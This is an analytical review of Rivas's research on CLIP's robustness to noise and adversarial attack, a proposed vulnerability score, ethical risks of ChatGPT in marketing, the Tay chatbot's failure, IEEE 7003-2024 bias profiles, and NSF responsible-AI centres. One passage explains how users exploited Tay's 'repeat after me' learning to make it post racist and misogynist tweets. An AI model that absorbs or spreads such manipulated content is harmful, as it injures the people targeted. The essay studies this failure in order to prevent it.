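Rashid and Rivas took 300 images from Caltech-256, a collection of pictures in 256 object categories, with at least one image from each category. They added random noise to each image in small steps and recorded the level at which CLIP first gave a wrong answer. CLIP mistook an aeroplane for a hot dog at a level of 0.10, but did not mistake a telephone for a soda can until 0.75. Rashid and Rivas did this with three types of noise, averaged the levels for each type to make a standard noise pattern, and applied the patterns to new images. For comparison, they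 used a well-known adversarial attack, which deliberately changes an image to make the model misclassify it.

| Condition | Accuracy | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.00% | – |
| Gaussian noise | 67.54% | 28.9% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 66.80% | 29.7% |
| Uniform noise | 66.56% | 29.9% |
| Deliberate attack | 9.35% | 90.2% |

The contrast between noise and attack is too large to be due to chance in the sample, but the exact figures are hard to interpret. Rashid and Rivas do not give the number of new images, which was probably not 300, since 67.54% of 300 is not a whole number. They also do not state the strength of the attack, and a weaker attack or heavier noise would have given different results. They cite earlier work by Dong and colleagues that recommends plotting accuracy against the strength of the disturbance. A public body would learn more from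 such a curve than from one point on it, particularly if it knew how noisy its own images were. It would also need to test its own kind of image, because results for pictures of penguins and playing cards are a poor guide to results for medical scans.

The paper's footer and the preprint record that Rivas submitted place it at a workshop called "AI for Social Impact", but Marist University's profile of Rivas places it at "AI for Public Missions". The programme from AAAI (2025), the association that ran the conference, lists the two as separate workshops. The profile is probably right, because the AI for Public Missions workshop asked for an "Application Context" section in every submission, and the paper opens with one. Rivas had another paper at the Social Impact workshop, which may explain the mix-up.

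### The Vulnerability Score

Rashid and Rivas combine the two kinds of loss into one number. Each loss is a share of the model's accuracy on clean images:

$$L_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{noise}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}} \times 100 \qquad L_{\text{attack}} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{attack}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}} \times 100$$

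$$\text{Vulnerability Score} = w_1 L_{\text{noise}} + w_2 L_{\text{attack}}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

Neither weight can be negative, and a higher score means a more vulnerable model. Rashid and Rivas do not calculate a score for CLIP or explain how to combine the three noise results. A simple average gives a noise loss of about 29.5%, and the attack loss is about 90.2%. With equal weights, CLIP's score is

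$$0.5 \times 29.5 + 0.5 \times 90.2 \approx 60$$

If noise gets 80% of the weight, the score falls to about 42, and if the attack gets 80%, it rises to about 78. Rashid and Rivas regard this flexibility as an advantage, since a user can stress whichever threat matters more. For a buyer it is also a risk. Suppose a rival model loses 50% of its accuracy to noise and 65% to the attack:

| Weight on noise | Weight on attack | CLIP | Rival model |
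|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 41.6 | 53.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 59.8 | 57.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 78.0 | 62.0 |

CLIP looks safer in the first row, and the rival looks safer in the other two. A seller who could choose the weights after seeing the results could often choose the winner. The buyer should therefore set the weights beforehand or ask for both losses. If one model does better on both losses, the weights cannot change the ranking.

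The score also leaves out the model's accuracy on clean images, which a buyer needs to know. A model that fell from 40% on clean images to 36% under both noise and attack would score 10, far better than CLIP, although CLIP is right about two-thirds of the time even with noise.

### Robustness and fairness

A low Vulnerability Score does not show that a model treats groups of people fairly, because the score only compares clean images with altered ones. Rashid and Rivas did not break down their results by group.

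Wang's study of older faces shows that a model can be much more robust to framing than another without being much fairer across age groups. When Wang left more space around each face, the models trained on RAF-DB lost between 26 and 44 points of accuracy on young people, while those trained on AffectNet changed by only about five. The AffectNet models still had age gaps of 11.7 and 13.7 points, close to the 13.6 to 15.2 points of the others.

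Vision-language models can also treat groups differently before anyone adds noise. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that two models, tested on photographs labelled by perceived race, classified 73% to 84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. The Vulnerability Score measures only the accuracy a model loses from its starting point, so it would miss errors already present there.

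A tester could check whether noise or an attack harms some groups more than others by using photographs of people and calculating the loss of accuracy from each separately for every group. If overall accuracy fell from 95% to 67%, it could be 67% for everyone, or 79% for one group and 55% for another of the same size.

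## Ethical analysis of chatbots and the IEEE standard on algorithmic bias

Comparing accuracy across groups works only when each input has a correct answer. A request for an advertisement has none, so a company that wants to use a chatbot fairly to write advertisements needs another way to judge it. In *Marketing with ChatGPT*, a commentary written within months of ChatGPT's release, Rivas and Liang Zhao started from general principles and collected no new data.

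### Benefits, risks and conditions

Rivas and Zhao think ChatGPT could transform marketing if companies deal with its ethical risks. They expect it to write product descriptions and promotional messages faster than people do, and perhaps better. They also expect it to summarise customer feedback, tailor emails to each customer, answer enquiries around the clock, suggest replies to call-centre staff and give product developers up-to-date information about users.

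Most of this is reasoning about what ChatGPT might do. The main example is a content marketing company that used it to write Twitter posts advertising a webinar. Rivas and Zhao reprint two of the posts and say that ChatGPT produced them much more efficiently than people would have. They give no timings, no human-written posts for comparison and no count of how many people registered. They also cite a study in which 70% of users preferred ChatGPT-powered interfaces to conventional ones. This somewhat supports using ChatGPT in customer service, but it doesn't support the claim about the quality of its writing.

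They list seven risks for marketers and two for consumers. The last column below shows who would probably suffer most from each.

| Risk | Listed under | Who would mainly bear it |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Marketers | Marketers and misled customers |
| Outdated information | Marketers | Marketers |
| Similar text for rival brands | Marketers | Marketers |
| Dependence on the tool | Marketers | Marketers |
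| Job losses | Marketers | Writers, analysts and service staff |
| Amplified social bias | Marketers | Consumers in the affected groups |
| Use without enough expertise | Marketers | Marketers and their customers |
| Collection of personal data | Consumers | Consumers |
| Lack of empathy | Consumers | Consumers |

Bias is oddly placed on this list. A company that sees biased content as a risk to itself may worry mainly about complaints, but people don't complain if they never learn that others got a better offer.

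The commentary is also inconsistent about how current ChatGPT's information is. Rivas and Zhao count "real-time data" as a benefit for product developers, then warn that the chatbot's answers are outdated by nature. In early 2023, the warning was the more accurate of the two claims. Chatbots can now search the web and read a company's records, so outdated answers are less of a problem. However, access to customer records makes the privacy risk more serious. Some chatbots can also send messages or issue refunds themselves, which leaves people less opportunity to check their work first.

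Rivas and Zhao base their ethical analysis on fairness, accountability and transparency, the three principles central to Baylor University's approach to AI. They draw ten recommendations from these principles. Companies should be open about their data and algorithms, look for bias and correct it, protect privacy, assess risks, accept responsibility for harm, keep monitoring the system, train staff in ethical decisions, have people review the output, hire data scientists and develop best practices.

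Few people would object to any of these, but the support for them is weaker than the citations suggest. For example, Rivas and Zhao write that Akter and colleagues advise companies to test "their ChatGPT" for bias, although that article appeared in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. They describe another 2021 article, on monitoring, in the same way. Advice about AI in general may well apply to ChatGPT, but that requires an argument. Rivas and Zhao also credit advice on risk assessment to "De Montjoye et al.", but the matching entry in their reference list is by De Bruyn and colleagues.

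Rivas and Zhao want companies to use diverse data sources and disclose what they used to train their models. A retailer that only sends requests to ChatGPT controls neither the training data nor its disclosure, so this advice should be addressed to OpenAI, which trained the model.

The retailer can still test the emails it gets back. Suppose it asks for the same promotional email for 200 invented customers who differ only in their names, with half the names typical of one ethnic group and half typical of another. If 60 emails in the first half offer a discount and only 45 in the second do, the gap is 15 percentage points, and the retailer can treat it like a gap in loan approval rates. This test would not catch an email that offers the discount in a condescending tone, so people would have to read the emails to find that.

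### The failure of Microsoft's Tay

*Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) examines Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay imitated an American teenager and learned from its conversations. Its "repeat after me" feature added each repeated phrase to its vocabulary, and some users exploited this to teach it racist and misogynist remarks. Within 16 hours Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. A week later the developers accidentally released it again during testing, and one repeated message reached more than 200,000 news feeds.

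Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay before the launch, but according to Rivas and colleagues, it lacked a filter to decide which messages Tay should learn from. Their advice to screen such messages follows directly from what happened. They also suggest that Tay might have succeeded on a better-moderated site such as GitHub, or on Twitter after 2018, when the company did more to curb abuse, but this is harder to support from a single case. They compare Tay with Xiaoice, a similar chatbot in China that had held 40 million conversations without major trouble. However, the two chatbots differed in users and language as well as platform.

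Rivas and Zhao later cited a 2019 conference version of this case study to support their advice that companies tell consumers clearly how they collect and use their data. The 2020 version does not give this advice. It better supports their recommendation to keep monitoring, because Tay passed Microsoft's tests but failed when the public started using it.

### IEEE 7003-2024 and intended bias

Unlike the two papers, the voluntary standard IEEE 7003-2024 gives companies a procedure to follow. According to IEEE (2025), its board approved the standard in December 2024 and published it on 24 January 2025, and anyone can download it for free.

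In its catalogue record, IEEE (2025) says the standard is meant to help the creators of autonomous intelligent systems "define, measure and communicate" how those systems use bias. Creators should also be able to show that they followed best practice to avoid "unwanted differential impact on stakeholders". IEEE does not expect a system to be free of bias, and its working group aims to make the most of productive bias while reducing the harmful kind.

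This is more honest than promising neutrality, because no system that ranks people can be neutral. But the organisation that benefits from the biases will usually be the one deciding which of them are productive. An employer may see a preference for people who can work late as productive, while applicants with young children see it as harmful. Writing the preference down doesn't settle the disagreement, but it makes the preference easier for other people to challenge.

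The bias profile is a running record of decisions and findings about bias. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes an approach that covers a system from its first design until the organisation retires it, and that returns to earlier steps when something changes.

### A hiring system, step by step

Suppose a hotel chain receives 3,000 applications a year for receptionist jobs. It builds a model to rank them, and recruiters interview the people near the top. The chain trained the model on 1,200 receptionists it had hired, counting those who stayed at least a year as successes.

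To open the bias profile, the chain records the model's purpose, its intended biases, such as a preference for people who speak several languages, and the limits within which it should operate. IEEE includes such limits in the standard to guard against harm from using an algorithm outside the conditions its makers tested. Here the model is for receptionists, so a manager needs a new evaluation before using it to rank chefs.

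**Identifying stakeholders.** The obvious stakeholders are applicants, recruiters and hotel managers. A team that talks to applicants might add people returning to work after years of caring for children, whose applications look different from those of people who never stopped working. In IEEE SA's *The Bias Against Bias*, Gerlinde Weger, who chairs the working group behind the standard, makes a similar point about facial recognition systems that did not work for everyone. Weger thinks the bias was probably unintentional and that a more diverse team would likely have found it before launch. That is plausible, but a diverse team can also miss things, so the later checks in the chain are still necessary.

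**Checking how the data represent them.** Suppose 450 of the 3,000 applicants (15%) have had a career break of more than two years, but only 48 of the 1,200 past hires (4%) had one. The model has few examples of such people to learn from, and past recruiters may have been reluctant to hire them. Like the bank in the loan example, the chain also doesn't know how the people it rejected would have done. It could start to find out by interviewing a random sample of applicants, regardless of their scores.

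**Assessing risk and impact.** An applicant the model wrongly ranks low loses the chance of a job and probably never learns why. More women than men take long breaks to care for children, so a penalty for breaks would affect women more, even if the model had no information about sex. The chain decides not to reject anyone based on the score alone.

IEEE says the standard includes criteria for choosing validation data, the separate examples on which a developer checks a finished model. The chain's old hiring records would be a poor choice because they may contain the bias the chain is looking for. Instead, recruiters read recent applications without seeing the model's scores and pick out 300 people who deserve an interview. The model does much worse on those with a career break. The developers find that it relies on the number of months since an applicant's last job, so they remove that feature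 and retrain it.

| Qualified applicants | Number | Shortlisted by the first model | Shortlisted by the revised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No career break | 200 | 160 (80%) | 156 (78%) |
| Career break | 100 | 55 (55%) | 72 (72%) |
| Gap | | 25 points | 6 points |

The revised model also finds more qualified people overall, 228 instead of 215. But the remaining gap has a margin of error of plus or minus about 10 points, so it may have disappeared or may still be as large as 16 points. The chain needs a larger sample to reduce that margin, and it should be a new one because the developers have already used this one to improve the model. The table also covers only qualified applicants, and equalized odds would require the chain to compare unqualified applicants too.

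IEEE's description of the standard also includes managing users' expectations, for example when they might confuse correlation with causation. If past receptionists who mentioned team sports tended to stay longer, the model may give higher scores to applicants who mention them. A recruiter who sees this might conclude that playing football makes someone a better receptionist.

Once the model is in use, the chain compares shortlisting rates for people with and without career breaks every three months. It decides before launch how large a gap will trigger a review, because changing the threshold later would be tempting. It also checks whether the applications themselves are changing. If most applicants start using chatbots to write them, patterns that the model learned from older applications may no longer hold.

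The chain ends up with a record that outsiders can inspect, which is an improvement on a general promise to test for bias. But IEEE's public description of the standard includes no fairness formula or maximum acceptable gap. A chain that kept the first model and carefully recorded its reasons could therefore have a complete bias profile and still have a 25-point gap.

### Voluntary guidance and binding rules

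*The New Regulatory Paradigm*, Huang and Rivas's paper on the standard, appears in Marist University's list of papers from a conference held in Las Vegas in April 2025. IEEE had published the standard less than twelve weeks earlier, so organisations had had little time to apply it, and any assessment of its impact on real systems had to be mostly a forecast.

The IEEE standard is voluntary, so "regulatory" is a strong word for it. Unlike a regulator, IEEE cannot fine a company or order it to withdraw a product. If the hotel chain stopped after the first step, nothing would happen to it unless it had promised a customer or business partner that it would follow the standard.

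The word makes more sense if it refers to how a standard can help with actual regulation. IEEE says creators should be able to explain their use of bias to regulatory authorities, among other audiences. DLA Piper suggested in February 2025 that parts of the standard might help organisations comply with the European Union's AI Act and Colorado's AI law, since both require organisations to find and reduce unintended bias. The hotel chain could reuse its evaluation results and stakeholder notes for that purpose.

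The chain could not assume that its bias profile would be enough to comply with the AI Act, which treats hiring software as high-risk and sets its own requirements. Companies that follow an officially recognised European standard can be presumed to meet the requirements it covers, but IEEE is not one of the three European bodies that write those standards. The chain would therefore have to check the bias profile against each of the Act's requirements.

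### CSEAI and CRAIG

Rivas has also tried to bring companies into this work through research centres. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has a programme of Industry–University Cooperative Research Centers, in which companies and government agencies work with academics and students. Marist University lists a $19,996 planning grant for 2022–2023 for Rivas to prepare such a centre, the Center for Standards and Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (CSEAI). The grant also supported Rivas while working on *Marketing with ChatGPT*.

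Baylor University's *Responsible AI* presents CSEAI as the university's NSF centre and says it develops methods for detecting and reducing bias. This could overstate the centre's status, because a speaker biography from Marist University describes Rivas as being in the planning phase of the centre.

The Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG) is a full centre with an NSF award that runs from 2025 to 2030. Its partners are Ohio State, Baylor, Northeastern and Rutgers universities. CRAIG describes itself as the only one of the programme's more than 80 active centres that deals exclusively with responsible AI and its governance.

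Marist's profile of Rivas calls him the director of CRAIG, but the centre's own list of leaders from November 2025 names Dennis Hirsch, a law professor at Ohio State, as director of the whole centre and Rivas as director of the Baylor site (CRAIG, 2025). The announcement from Ohio State's Translational Data Analytics Institute, *TDAI Affiliate Faculty to Lead New NSF-Funded Center on Responsible AI* (2025), also has Hirsch leading the centre. Baylor was using the title "site director" for Rivas by March 2025, when Baylor University's *Navigating the Ethical Dilemmas of AI* (2025) summarised a podcast interview in which he stressed the need to approach new technology from an ethical perspective.

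The centre's own list is more authoritative, so "Baylor site director" is the safer description of Rivas's role in 2025. Marist's description may refer to his leadership of one of the centre's awards, which its profile also mentions. But Marist is not a partner university, so his role may have changed when he moved there.

Marist lists the award as $510,814, or about $102,000 a year. That would not pay for much research, but CRAIG explains that NSF funds the centre's administration and helps to form partnerships, while other government bodies pay for research they need. Faculty at the four universities can apply to CRAIG for money for their own projects.

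Northeastern Global News lists Meta, Cisco, Honda Research, Nationwide, Worthington Steel and Bread Financial as early industry partners. In its coverage, John Basl, a philosopher who directs the Northeastern site, said that companies are equipped to comply with existing laws but lack the infrastructure for responsible AI beyond legal compliance. Cansu Canca, who directs Northeastern's Responsible AI Practice, added that responsible AI is typically the first part of a project that companies cut.

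If Canca is right, a voluntary standard is weak because a company short of money can drop the bias profile without breaking any law. A centre like CRAIG could make the profile cheaper to follow, for instance by developing tests that several companies can share.

CRAIG's dependence on industry also has a drawback. According to Baylor University's *Center on Responsible AI and Governance*, CRAIG hopes to increase the adoption of AI by making systems more trustworthy. But sometimes the right conclusion of a bias assessment is that an organisation should not use a system at all, and researchers may find it harder to say so to a company that is also their partner.
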